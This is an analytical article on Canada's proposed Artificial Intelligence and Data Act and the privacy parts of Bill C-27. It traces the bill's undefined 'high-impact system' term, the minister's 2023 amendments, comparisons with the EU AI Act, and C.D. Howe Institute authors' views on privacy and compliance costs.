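# The C.D. Howe Institute on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

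## What the bill proposed in 2022, and who was commenting

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The House of Commons gave the bill second reading, which is approval in principle, on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed in January 2025 because of prorogation, the formal end of a session of Parliament. A few authors at the C.D. Howe Institute, an economic policy think tank in Toronto, were among those who wrote about the bill and what should follow it.

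### Three acts in one bill

Parts 1 and 2 of the bill dealt with privacy. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the federal rules on how businesses handle personal information, which dated from 2000, and let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a small tribunal to hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and impose penalties. A bill introduced in November 2020 had contained earlier versions of both acts, but it died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021 (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, Library of Parliament).

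AIDA surprised many people, according to Teresa Scassa (2023) in *Regulating AI in Canada*, because the government had neither discussed it in public nor consulted on it beforehand. Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, notes that the prime minister's December 2021 instructions to Champagne mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination and support for research.

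### What AIDA would have required

AIDA applied to private businesses whose AI work crossed a provincial or national border, because under the constitution Ottawa can regulate international and interprovincial trade, while commerce inside a province is largely the province's responsibility. Within that limit, it covered anyone who designed or developed an AI system, made one available for use or managed its operations, and anyone who processed or supplied data about human activities for such work. It did not apply to federal government institutions or to any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, and the government could add further exemptions later.

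The Act defined the two things it was meant to prevent, harm and biased output. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that, without justification, treated a person adversely on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. This included indirect differentiation and differentiation on a combination of grounds, but not measures meant to reduce a group's existing disadvantage. Scassa objected that the definition of harm left out injury to groups and communities, where an algorithm's bias is often clearest.

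The main duties fell on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact system". The business first had to assess whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the business had to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. It had to keep records, including its reasons for classifying the system as it did. Anyone who put a high-impact system on the market, or ran one, had to publish a plain-language description of its use, outputs and safeguards. If use of the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the responsible business had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. A separate duty covered how businesses anonymized data and managed it afterwards, whether or not the system was high-impact.

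The bill gave the minister the power to enforce it. He could demand records, and he could order a business to undergo an audit at its own expense and fix what the audit found. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, he could order the business to stop using it or offering it. He could also file an order in the Federal Court, which made it enforceable as a court order.

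The Act also provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. The *Bill C-27 summary* from the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), said the commissioner would monitor companies and order outside audits. The post was weaker in the text of the Act, which said the minister "may" designate a senior department official as commissioner. That official would hold only the powers the minister chose to delegate, which could not include the power to make regulations.

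The bill proposed large penalties and set the maximum fines in the Act itself. The maximums depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the route for serious cases, or by the simpler summary procedure.

| Offence | Maximum for an organization | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties above, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Indictment: the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue. Summary: the greater of $5 million and 2% | Indictment: a fine at the court's discretion. Summary: $50,000 |
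| Using personal information known to be unlawfully obtained to build or run AI; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm; releasing one to defraud the public and causing substantial economic loss | Indictment: the greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue. Summary: the greater of $20 million and 4% | Indictment: a fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both. Summary: $100,000, up to two years less a day, or both |

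A business charged with breaching its duties could defend itself by showing due diligence. The Act also allowed administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, but it did not set amounts or a procedure for them.

### The missing definition

Almost everything in that scheme depended on the term "high-impact system", which the 2022 text defined only as a system that met criteria "established in regulations". Regulations are detailed rules that a government makes under an existing law, without a new vote in Parliament. The bill gave the power to write the criteria to the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet.

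The criteria were the most important of many items left for later. Scassa went through the bill clause by clause and found that cabinet would also settle how a business should carry out its assessment, what its mitigation and monitoring should involve, how it should anonymize data, when harm was "material", who was qualified to audit, and nearly the whole system of administrative penalties. The minister would settle the details of record-keeping, public descriptions and notices of harm. Because there were no rules yet to examine, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the government's statement on how the bill squared with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, said that the future rules on AIDA's requirements and administrative penalties would have to meet Charter standards.

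Suppose a company in Ontario sold employers across Canada a program that ranked job applicants. In the summer of 2022 its lawyers could have worked out a fair amount:

- AIDA would cover the company, since it designed an AI system and sold it across provincial lines. Had it sold only within Ontario, it would probably have escaped, on Scassa's reading of the trade clause.
- A ranking was a recommendation or prediction, so a program that pushed women down the list without justification would produce biased output, even if it never used sex as an input.
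- The company would have to assess its program and record its reasoning. If the program turned out to be high-impact, duties to mitigate, monitor, publish and notify would follow, and the employers who ran it would have duties of their own.
- The worst fine for neglecting those duties would be $10 million, or 3% of global revenue once revenue passed about $333 million.

They could not have worked out whether the program was high-impact, and so whether most of those duties applied. Even if they had assumed it was, they could not have told the engineers what to do, because the bill didn't specify whether the company had to test its rankings for differences between groups, how large a difference was acceptable, or what evidence an auditor would accept. The starting date was also unknown, since cabinet would set it by order. A prudent company might have guessed that the bill would cover hiring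 software, but it could not have estimated the cost of compliance, and a competitor could just as reasonably have read the bill the other way.

### The argument over deferral

Champagne defended the bill by arguing that the technology would keep changing. Opening the second-reading debate on 4 November 2022, he described a law designed to "grow and evolve over time" (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). It would immediately set clear limits on the worst conduct and leave room for regulations that government would develop with industry and civil society.

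The fuller case came in March 2023, in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It gave three reasons for putting the criteria in regulations: precision about which systems needed regulating, compatibility with foreign frameworks such as the European Union's AI law, and easier updating. It also named seven factors that the government would weigh:

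- evidence of risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
- harm that had already occurred
- whether people could realistically opt out
- imbalances of economic or social position, or the age of those affected
- how well another law already covered the risk

The document contained important new information for the company with the ranking program. The systems "of interest" to the government included those that screen people for employment or for services such as credit, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety. The firm that built a high-impact system would test it and document its limits. The firm that ran it would check that its own use was appropriate, monitor the results and publish the description, and would be liable only for failures in its own part.

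None of this was binding, and the seven factors were not weighted. Most of them point towards treating hiring software as high-impact, since an applicant can seldom opt out and has little power against an employer. The last factor could point the other way, because human rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring. The government replied that people may never learn that a biased system has sorted them, and so never complain. That is a good reply, but there were still no regulations in March 2023, so it was an argument about what they ought to contain.

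After the bill passed, the government planned to spend six months on consultation, twelve months drafting the rules and three months consulting on the draft, with three more months before the first rules took effect. The process would take two years, and no rules would be in force before 2025. For the first years after that, the government planned to focus mainly on education and voluntary compliance.

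Opponents answered that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing its scope. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, called the definition a tautology in the House on 7 March 2023 and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca). The companion document appeared the same month. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called it an "information and marketing document" that failed to answer the fundamental criticisms.

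Scassa made the most developed case. She thought that rules aimed at preventing harm in advance probably suited AI, but she called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and disputed the government's claim that leaving its content to regulations made the law agile. She argued that agility comes from a regulator that can experiment, measure results and adjust, for instance by letting firms try out products under supervision. AIDA created no independent regulator to do this. The minister would write the rules, enforce them and also promote the AI industry, with a commissioner who had no security of tenure. She also warned that the regulations might never arrive. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law gave individuals a right to sue that depended on further regulations, and twelve years later nobody had drafted them. She advised scrapping AIDA and starting again with a proper consultation.

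The government had a good reason to want flexibility, since technical thresholds fixed in statute in 2022 would have become outdated. That is a reason to make a list of high-impact systems easy to amend, but it does not explain why the bill had no list. Parliament could have put a first set of classes in the Act and let cabinet revise it, which is roughly what the minister did later in 2023 when he proposed a list. The promised consultation could not fully address May's complaint either, because it would begin only after members had cast their final votes.

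### The C.D. Howe Institute and its outlook before the bill

May, Sookman and Scassa were not writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a registered charity whose stated mission is to raise Canadians' living standards through economically sound public policies. The Institute publishes its longer studies as Commentaries and E-Briefs, which staff and then outside experts review. It also publishes op-eds, podcasts and Intelligence Memos, which are short signed opinion pieces laid out like office memos. The Institute takes no corporate positions on policy, so the views in its publications are those of the people who signed them. Its funding comes from a mix of sources, including companies, and its *Quality, Independence and Nonpartisanship* states that it accepts no donation that stipulates a result.

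Daniel Schwanen, then the Institute's vice-president of research, set out his general view of digital regulation eight months before Bill C-27 appeared. His Intelligence Memo of 7 October 2021, *Ill-Thought Regulation Risks Canadian Access to the Full Benefits of Digital Technology* (Schwanen 2021), addressed the incoming Parliament. It covered privacy, online content and competition law, and did not mention AI. Schwanen analysed the bill itself two years after the memo.

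Schwanen accepted that there was something to regulate, calling broad trust that technology will not be misused "a foundational public good". But he worried that onerous privacy requirements that add little to anyone's privacy, or barriers to moving data across borders, could considerably harm smaller firms trying to grow. He reminded members that the government's own 2019 Digital Charter included digital innovation among its aims, and he cited Bank of Canada figures showing that employers' demand for digital jobs had risen 60 percent in a year, compared with 20 percent for other jobs. Those figures show the digital economy's importance, but not that regulation was holding it back, and the memo did not estimate what any given rule would cost.

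Schwanen also wanted the Data Commissioner to coordinate closely with the privacy, competition and security authorities, and to emphasize the innovation side of the job. The 2021 federal budget had funded the post, and Scassa treats it as the forerunner of AIDA's commissioner. Scassa later objected that AIDA's commissioner would sit inside the department responsible for promoting innovation.

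## The minister's amendments of 2023 and the comparison with Europe

On 26 September 2023, Champagne opened hearings on Bill C-27 at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology by promising five changes to AIDA, recorded in the committee's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023). He would list the classes of high-impact system, a term the bill had left undefined, create separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and distinguish the firms that develop AI from those that run it. He would also strengthen the commissioner and align AIDA more closely with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law that sorts AI uses by risk.

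The minister brought no wording for his amendments, and Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked whether members had amendments in front of them or only ideas. An overview letter followed on 3 October. Eight days later, Burns, Promislow and colleagues (2023) summarized it for clients of the law firm Bennett Jones in *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*, listing seven proposed classes. On 20 October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) sent draft amendments to the privacy part only, because the committee had agreed to wait for the AIDA text. The department sent that text with its letter of 28 November.

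### What the amendments changed

Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be placed in one of these classes:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination
2. decisions on whether to provide a service to an individual, what type, at what cost and in what order of priority
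3. the use of biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation or ranking of content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that the Food and Drugs Act already covers
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
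7. assistance to police and other peace officers in enforcing the law

Parliament would have voted on a first list, which cabinet could then have changed by regulation. Before changing it, cabinet would have had to consider the risk and severity of adverse impacts, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. Sookman (2023) called these factors a significant improvement in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*. He pointed out, however, that cabinet would only have had to consider them, so it could still have listed a use that another regulator was handling well.

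The 2022 text had put designers, sellers and operators under the single label of "person responsible". The amendments gave each its own duties. A developer who supplied a machine learning model for a high-impact system had to adopt measures on training data and biased output, and write a model card. The firm that first put the finished system on the market had to assess the system's foreseeable harms, reduce them, test whether the reductions worked, build in features for human oversight and write an operating manual. The operator had to maintain human oversight of the system, collect users' feedback and publish a plain-language description. If the operator confirmed that the system had caused serious harm, the operator had to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until it had better safeguards.

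The amendments gave makers of general-purpose systems, meaning those designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, similar duties with two additions. The maker had to use best efforts to ensure that the public could recognize the system's text, images, audio and video as AI-generated, if necessary with free software. It also had to have a qualified third party assess its compliance before release, which the amendments did not require for high-impact systems. Any AI system that a person might mistake for a human, whatever its class, had to identify itself as AI.

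The commissioner would take over the minister's investigative powers and gain new ones, including the power to enter business premises and test systems. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner would have to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. This partly met Scassa's objection that one minister would both regulate the industry and promote it. But the commissioner would still work inside the minister's department, the minister would still issue the orders requiring companies to fix or withdraw a system, and he would exercise the commissioner's powers himself if he designated no commissioner.

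### The hiring software under the new text

The amendments would have settled how the law applied to the Ontario company that sold software for ranking job applicants. Its program fell in the first class, regardless of how much harm it was likely to do. The company would have had to assess and test the program and write the manual, and the employers who used it would have had to supervise its operation and publish the description.

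Engineers would have learned much less from the amendments. These set eight requirements for a high-impact system before its release, but all except the requirement to test the safeguards depended on regulations that nobody had written, so most of the engineers' questions from 2022 remained unanswered. Regulations would also set the deadline for programs already on the market.

Sookman argued that businesses would be unable to tell whether AIDA covered them. He overstated the problem, since a program that ranks job applicants was clearly covered, but he was right that the limits of the employment class were unclear. The class covered any use of AI "in matters relating to" employment decisions, which might include a tool that only schedules interviews. The department replied in its guide to the amendments that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use would need little mitigation, but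 as Sookman noted, the guide had no legal force.

### How AIDA compared with the EU act

The EU act was also unfinished. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy 2023), written for a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compared that proposal with the original AIDA. The table adds the Canadian amendments to that comparison.

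| | AIDA, 2022 text | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | EU act, 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Private businesses in interprovincial or international trade | The same, but duties begin only when a system or model reaches the market or goes into use | Public and private bodies whose systems people use in the EU, wherever the provider is based; military systems excluded |
| High risk | Criteria left to regulations | Seven classes in a schedule that cabinet could amend | AI in products already under certain EU safety rules, plus a list of other systems in an annex |
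| Banned uses | None listed | None listed | Uses that pose an unacceptable risk |
| Oversight | The minister, assisted by a commissioner from his department | The commissioner investigates and the minister issues most orders | National authorities enforce and a European board advises |

Liauw and Krishnamurthy thought AIDA fell well short of the European proposal, and asked Ottawa to define high-impact systems in the Act, extend it to the federal government and create an independent regulator. The amendments met only the request for a definition. As an example of government use, Liauw and Krishnamurthy cited the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), whose use of the facial recognition software Clearview AI breached the federal Privacy Act. The amended AIDA would have put duties on a company selling such software across a border to the police, but none on the RCMP for using it.

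The EU proposal and AIDA differed just as much over bans. The EU proposal banned some uses in advance, whatever safeguards a firm offered. Under AIDA, a company could have sold a system for any otherwise legal purpose, including inferring people's state of mind from biometric data, provided it met the duties for that class of system. The minister could have ordered companies to withdraw systems, but only case by case.

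### Was it alignment?

Champagne had grounds for claiming closer alignment. The amendments replaced AIDA's definition of AI with one close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). As in the EU act, duties would begin when a system reached the market, and anyone who substantially changed a system would become responsible for the result. Firms would also keep a written accountability framework comparable to the EU's required quality management system. A company selling in both Canada and the EU could have reused some of its paperwork.

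In March 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* that AIDA now covered a much wider range of systems than the EU act. By then the European draft covered only essential services, whereas AIDA's second class covered all services to individuals. The EU did not treat content moderation as high-risk, and it exempted listed systems that posed no significant risk of harm. AIDA had no such exemption. In ITIF's example, a family-owned phone repair shop that used AI to decide whose phone to fix first would fall in the same class as a business pricing life insurance.

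The example shows how broad the wording was, but it leaves out AIDA's limit to international and interprovincial trade. A shop with only local customers might well have fallen outside the Act, although a company that sold it the software across a border would not have. Under the amendments, the commissioner would also have had to consider the size of a business when enforcing the Act. ITIF's complaint about the missing exemption still holds, because neither the trade limit nor the provision on size would have helped a larger firm with an equally harmless system.

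ITIF's warning about costs rests on weaker evidence. It cited an EU estimate that a small business could spend up to €400,000 on compliance for one high-risk product, and calculated that this would cut the profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover by 40 percent. The calculation uses the top of the range and implies a profit of €1 million. It shows that compliance could hurt a small firm, but it can't serve as an estimate for Canada, because it is based on the European rules and the cost of AIDA depended largely on regulations that did not exist.

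A year later the law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) concluded that AIDA had not harmonized Canadian rules with those of its trading partners. It wanted any future law to provide for mutual recognition, so that companies complying in one market could easily enter the other. The amendments had no such provision, which supports the firm's conclusion better than its main example, the claim that AIDA automatically deemed general-purpose AI "high-risk". In fact the amended text gave general-purpose systems their own duties, and treated one as high-impact only if an intended use fell in a listed class. Sookman's narrower claim, that AIDA regulated some of these systems more heavily than the EU would, is easier to defend.

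Jim Balsillie, a technology investor and co-founder of the Council of Canadian Innovators, wanted AIDA "scrapped completely", but alignment with Europe was not his concern. In his statement to the committee on 31 October 2023, published by openparliament.ca, he objected that the Act created no independent expert regulator and gave people no right to contest decisions made with AI, such as those on insurance, school admissions or credit. He dismissed the amendments Champagne had promised as "unspecified". Their wording came out four weeks later and met neither objection. ITIF also told the committee to start over, but for nearly the opposite reason. It thought existing laws already prevented most of the harm, while Balsillie rejected the idea that regulating AI holds back innovation.

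In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Canada would have been aligning itself with rules that were still changing three years later.

### A student's memo to the minister

The C.D. Howe Institute published a memo to Champagne on 26 October 2023, after his overview letter on the amendments and before their full text. Napas Thein, who wrote the memo, was a master's student in public policy at the University of Toronto's Munk School and the first runner-up in the Institute's Intelligence Memo competition for graduate students. In *Canada Needs its Own AI Regulatory Framework*, Thein (2023) argued that Ottawa supported AI research and commercialization but lacked the clear regulatory framework that other jurisdictions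 were building. The EU had an AI act, China had rules on generative AI, and Canada had only "announced plans" for AIDA.

Thein made four recommendations:

- Ottawa should develop guidance "and possibly legislation" on privacy, data processing, security and misuse, and plan for social and economic effects such as job losses.
- It should encourage the provinces to teach AI in high schools.
- It should pay for small businesses and nonprofits to have temporary access to approved AI tools.
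- It should fund free AI training for the same groups and for community organizations.

Thein was right that Canada had no general AI law in force, but AIDA was already more than an announced plan. The House had approved it in principle six months earlier, and the committee was studying it. The memo's first recommendation is that the minister consider legislating. He had already introduced AIDA, and the memo does not discuss the bill's contents or the seven classes, which had been public for about three weeks.

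Thein also wrote that the EU "has adopted" its act, and linked to a text from the European Parliament, one of the bodies that had to approve the law. The act was still a proposal in January 2024, the date of the draft that ITIF cited.

Thein wrote in the memo that 35 percent of Canadian firms deployed some form of AI, against 72 percent in the United States, but gave no source. The figures match a survey by the consulting firm KPMG, reported in Global News' *Canadian firms risk falling behind U.S. as AI adoption lags, report warns*. In February 2023 KPMG polled 90 Canadian and 160 American companies, all with revenue of at least $500 million. ITIF's much lower figure for Canada, 3.1 percent, comes from Statistics Canada's *Survey of Advanced Technology, 2022* (2023), which sampled about 13,300 enterprises of all sizes from a population of about 170,000.

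Both figures can be correct. If ten of 1,000 firms are very large, and 35 percent of those ten use AI while just under 3 percent of the others do, the overall rate is 3.1 percent, because small firms far outnumber large ones. KPMG also sampled only 90 firms, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way even if the sample was random. The American lead is too wide for that margin to explain, so Thein's claim that Canada lagged holds for very large companies. It was a mistake to present the figure as the rate for "firms" in general.

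Survey results differ partly because of business size and partly because surveys count different things as using AI. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) covered AI used to produce goods or deliver services, which may leave out an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. It found that 19.2 percent of businesses used AI in the year before the spring of 2026, up from 6.1 percent two years earlier. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the rate was only 27.8 percent. A KPMG survey of 753 business leaders found that 93 percent of organizations used AI, according to Chouiekh's *Canadian businesses are adopting AI, but very few are seeing returns* (2025).

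The Statistics Canada figure would have supported Thein's argument better, because two of the four recommendations concerned small businesses and nonprofits, and KPMG had surveyed only companies with revenue of $500 million or more.

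## Daniel Schwanen's analysis of Bill C-27 in November 2023

*Getting Personal* (Schwanen 2023), a 14-page E-Brief published on 20 November, was the longest study of Bill C-27 by a C.D. Howe Institute author and was mainly about privacy. Schwanen analysed the CPPA and the tribunal act and discussed AIDA mostly in a footnote, where he described it as a complement to privacy law because one of its aims was to limit AI systems' harmful use of personal data.

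That description fits AIDA's rules on unlawfully obtained and anonymized data, but not its main duties, which concerned harm and biased output. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) pointed out in an April submission to the Commons industry committee that AIDA's definition of harm left out privacy, so a company assessing a high-impact system would not have had to consider privacy. To fill this gap, the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, wanted the CPPA to require privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities, such as using AI to decide who gets a loan.

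Schwanen published his paper a month after the minister's draft privacy amendments and eight days before the text of the AIDA amendments, so he could respond to the wording on privacy but not on AI. Apart from his paper and Thein's student memo, no Institute publication or testimony on AIDA from between June 2022 and December 2024 has come to light. The day before the minister introduced the bill, von Finckenstein and Denham (2022) wrote about Canada's digital regulators in *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (I)*.

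### The new privacy rules

The CPPA would have replaced the privacy provisions of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Schwanen thought the change was overdue, because PIPEDA gave companies too little incentive to comply and had fallen behind the laws of the European Union, California and Quebec.

Under the CPPA, a company asking for consent would have had to explain in plain language how it would collect the information, the reasonably foreseeable consequences, and who else would receive the information. It would also have needed a privacy management program, which the commissioner could ask to see. People could have asked a company to delete their data, but the company could have refused if its retention policy already set a date for disposal and it told them how long remained.

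The act would also have let companies use some data without consent. If a retailer deleted the names from its purchase records but kept postal codes and birth dates, the records would be "de-identified". They would no longer identify anyone directly, but someone could still recover the names by matching the records to another database. The retailer could use them without consent for internal research, analysis and development, which would presumably include training an AI model. If it altered the records so thoroughly that nobody could identify a customer by any means, they would count as "anonymized" and the act would not apply to them.

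A separate exception covered personal information in which a company had a "legitimate interest". Scassa listed the main conditions in testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 26 October 2023). The interest had to outweigh any adverse effect on the person, a reasonable person had to expect the use, and the company could not use the information to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

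After an inquiry, the commissioner could have ordered a company that broke the rules to comply. He could also have recommended that the new tribunal impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was higher. According to the Library of Parliament, a company convicted of breaching certain provisions, or of obstructing the commissioner, would have faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 percent. AIDA had the same ceilings for its two groups of offences. People affected by a breach could also have sued once the finding against the company was final.

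Schwanen wrote that PIPEDA already allowed such penalties for data security failures, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada told the committee that PIPEDA allowed none. The Office wanted the CPPA's penalties to cover more breaches. Those penalties did not apply to the central rule that a company may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

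### Why privacy rules have economic value

Some economists once saw privacy as a way of concealing information that markets need. An insurer that cannot learn about its customers' risks, for instance, may misprice its policies. Schwanen replied that privacy also has economic benefits. It protects people from discrimination and identity theft, and it leaves them free to explore ideas, which can lead to innovation. It also makes people more willing to share information. Patients who trust that their records will stay confidential, for example, are more likely to let medical researchers use them.

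Companies have some reason to protect privacy even without a law, because customers may leave a firm that misuses their data. Schwanen argued that this market may not work properly, since people often can't tell how much they are giving away. For example, someone who shares her location with a weather app can't object to it recording her movements all day if she doesn't know that it does. The company knows what it collects, so it is better able to prevent misuse, and regulation can make it do so.

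Schwanen drew on Daniel Solove, a legal scholar who argued in 2013 that consent alone cannot protect people, because harm often comes from data that different organizations have gathered and combined over time. Solove still opposed rules that override people's own choices, and preferred basic standards and gentle prompts. Schwanen thought the CPPA largely followed this advice. It strengthened consent and protection against misuse but still let individuals decide how much to share.

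In *Ottawa should beware pitfalls in new rules addressing privacy* (2023), the C.D. Howe Institute's press release for the paper, Schwanen judged that the bill struck a good balance. He warned that critics who wanted a "more paternalistic approach" could jeopardize the benefits of sharing data. Banning a use that customers have agreed to would be paternalistic because it would override their choice. The term fits Dufresne's proposal less well, since letting customers have their data deleted despite a company's retention policy would give them more control.

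### The dispute over a "fundamental right"

The draft amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada declared privacy a fundamental right in the bill's preamble and added "fundamental" before "right of privacy" in the CPPA's purpose clause. They also strengthened protection for minors and gave the commissioner more freedom to settle cases by agreement. Schwanen objected only to the "fundamental right" wording.

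Schwanen could not see what calling privacy a "fundamental right" would achieve in practice, since Canadian courts already treated it as quasi-constitutional. He feared the phrase would signal that privacy should always take precedence over beneficial uses of data. The CPPA did not define privacy, and Schwanen thought it should not. But without a definition, the commissioner or the officials writing regulations could interpret the right very broadly and give too little weight to the research and innovation that Canadians would lose. The bill already let organizations disclose de-identified data for some socially beneficial purposes, and he asked why the economic gains from private research should not count as well.

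The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had argued the opposite to the committee in April. It expected the law to serve both privacy and commerce, but wanted privacy to prevail in the rare cases where they unavoidably conflicted. It treated the Supreme Court's decisions as a reason to put the right into the statute, whereas Schwanen thought they made the change unnecessary. Scassa told the committee that she generally supported Dufresne's recommendations, the first of which was to recognize the right.

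Others thought the minister's wording was too weak. Daniel Therrien, Dufresne's predecessor, wanted other sections of the CPPA to state the right too, according to Tech Newsday's *Fundamental privacy rights of Canadian should trump business rights in conflicts* (2023). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed and told the committee that a statement of purpose might matter only when a court later reviewed a decision. If Parliament put the right into the test for appropriate purposes, the right would count whenever someone weighed a company's interests against a customer's.

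Geist's point weakens Schwanen's objection. If the minister's wording would have had little influence on individual decisions, it was unlikely to make privacy prevail in every case. The commissioner also considered costs, proposing to require impact assessments only for high-risk activities because a general requirement could overburden small and medium-sized firms. Schwanen's objection about uncertainty was stronger, since the draft amendments did not explain how a company should resolve a conflict between privacy and a useful purpose.

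The government later went ahead with the wording Schwanen opposed. Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced in June 2026, recognizes privacy as a fundamental right but also revives the exception for legitimate interests, according to Mondaq (2026). The government evidently thought that recognizing the right was compatible with allowing commercial uses without consent. Geist (2026) doubted its commitment for a different reason, arguing that the right means little without an independent regulator with the power and standing to defend it.

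### Compliance costs and provincial rules

Schwanen also worried about the cost of a stricter law, especially for small firms. Many compliance costs do not rise in proportion to a company's size. For example, a hypothetical privacy program costing $50,000 a year would consume 5 percent of revenue at a firm that takes in $1 million, but only 0.05 percent at one that takes in $100 million. Schwanen accepted that the CPPA's existing requirements might be worth their cost, which he did not estimate. He wanted Parliament to add no more requirements until businesses had put the existing ones into practice, and to correct any weaknesses at the bill's five-year review.

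A month earlier, Geist had given the committee a reason to doubt that plan. PIPEDA also had a mandatory five-year review, but the government took years to act on the first review's recommendations, and Geist said no effective review had followed. He advised members to choose rules they could accept until 2035 or even 2040.

Schwanen's other concern was a patchwork of federal and provincial rules. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia already had privacy laws for business, and Ontario was considering one, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa and provinces should harmonize privacy laws, says think tank*. A provincial law that was at least as strong as the CPPA could have replaced it within that province, but the CPPA would still have applied to data that crossed a provincial border. A Quebec shop with online customers in Ontario might therefore have had to follow both laws. Schwanen expected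 businesses to keep a separate policy for each jurisdiction, apply the strictest rules everywhere, or leave small provinces where compliance cost more than the market was worth.

This is a good argument for common rules, but not for lenient ones. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, told the committee that Quebec already required businesses to assess the legal framework of the place where they sent personal data. Many companies would have to do this anyway, so he suggested putting the same requirement in the CPPA. That would have made the federal law stricter and brought it closer to Quebec's. Bennett thought it might also help when the European Commission assessed whether Canadian law still protected data adequately. Schwanen also wanted to keep the European Union's approval, which lets companies transfer data to Canada without extra safeguards.

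### Four recommendations

Schwanen proposed four measures to make the CPPA cheaper and easier to use:

1. The federal government and business should run a joint education campaign on the risks and benefits of sharing data. If people knew the usual terms, they could spot a company whose policy differed from them.
2. Ottawa should use its power over trade to seek common privacy standards across Canada, or get governments to recognize one another's standards. Provinces without a comparable law could adopt the federal one by reference.
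3. Small businesses that do not handle sensitive information should have simpler procedures, plain-language templates and more time to comply.
4. Governments should set up an advisory Privacy Council of regulators, consumers, businesses and researchers. It would review how well the law worked and help create regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision.

The third proposal most directly addresses the problem of cost, but it depends on the meaning of "sensitive information," which the bill left vague. Bennett pointed out to the committee that the CPPA used the phrase throughout but defined it only for minors' data. An app for booking medical appointments would almost certainly handle sensitive information, but a clothing shop that kept its customers' measurements could not have been sure whether it qualified for the easier terms.

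The sandboxes resemble the supervised trials that Scassa wanted for AI, but she wanted a regulator to run them, while Schwanen's council could only have given advice.

### What the paper implies for AI

Schwanen noted that the CPPA rested on the same federal trade power as AIDA. His concern about a patchwork of rules therefore applies to AI as well, though he did not say so. A company expanding from one province to the rest of Canada could have faced different rules for the same software.

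Schwanen also recognized that regulations "still to come" would have a significant effect on Canadians, and he wanted those drafting them to consider economic growth. He did not object to how much the bill left to regulations, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did, because cabinet could have used them to exempt certain business activities from the CPPA entirely.

Scassa pointed the committee to the CPPA's exception for publicly available personal information, which would have let companies use such information without consent if regulations specified it. Cabinet could therefore have allowed a company to collect photographs from social media for a facial recognition database, as Clearview AI had done. She wanted Parliament to set the limits in the act itself. Schwanen's concern about uncertainty supports her position and applies equally to AIDA's failure to define a high-impact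 system.

The CPPA would also have given people a right to an explanation of automated predictions, recommendations and decisions about them. Schwanen thought members of a group who discovered discrimination through these explanations could demand changes to the system, and noted that lawyers expected class actions. He did not mention that the right covered only decisions with a "significant impact". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted to remove that limit because it would probably exclude online advertising and personalized news feeds.

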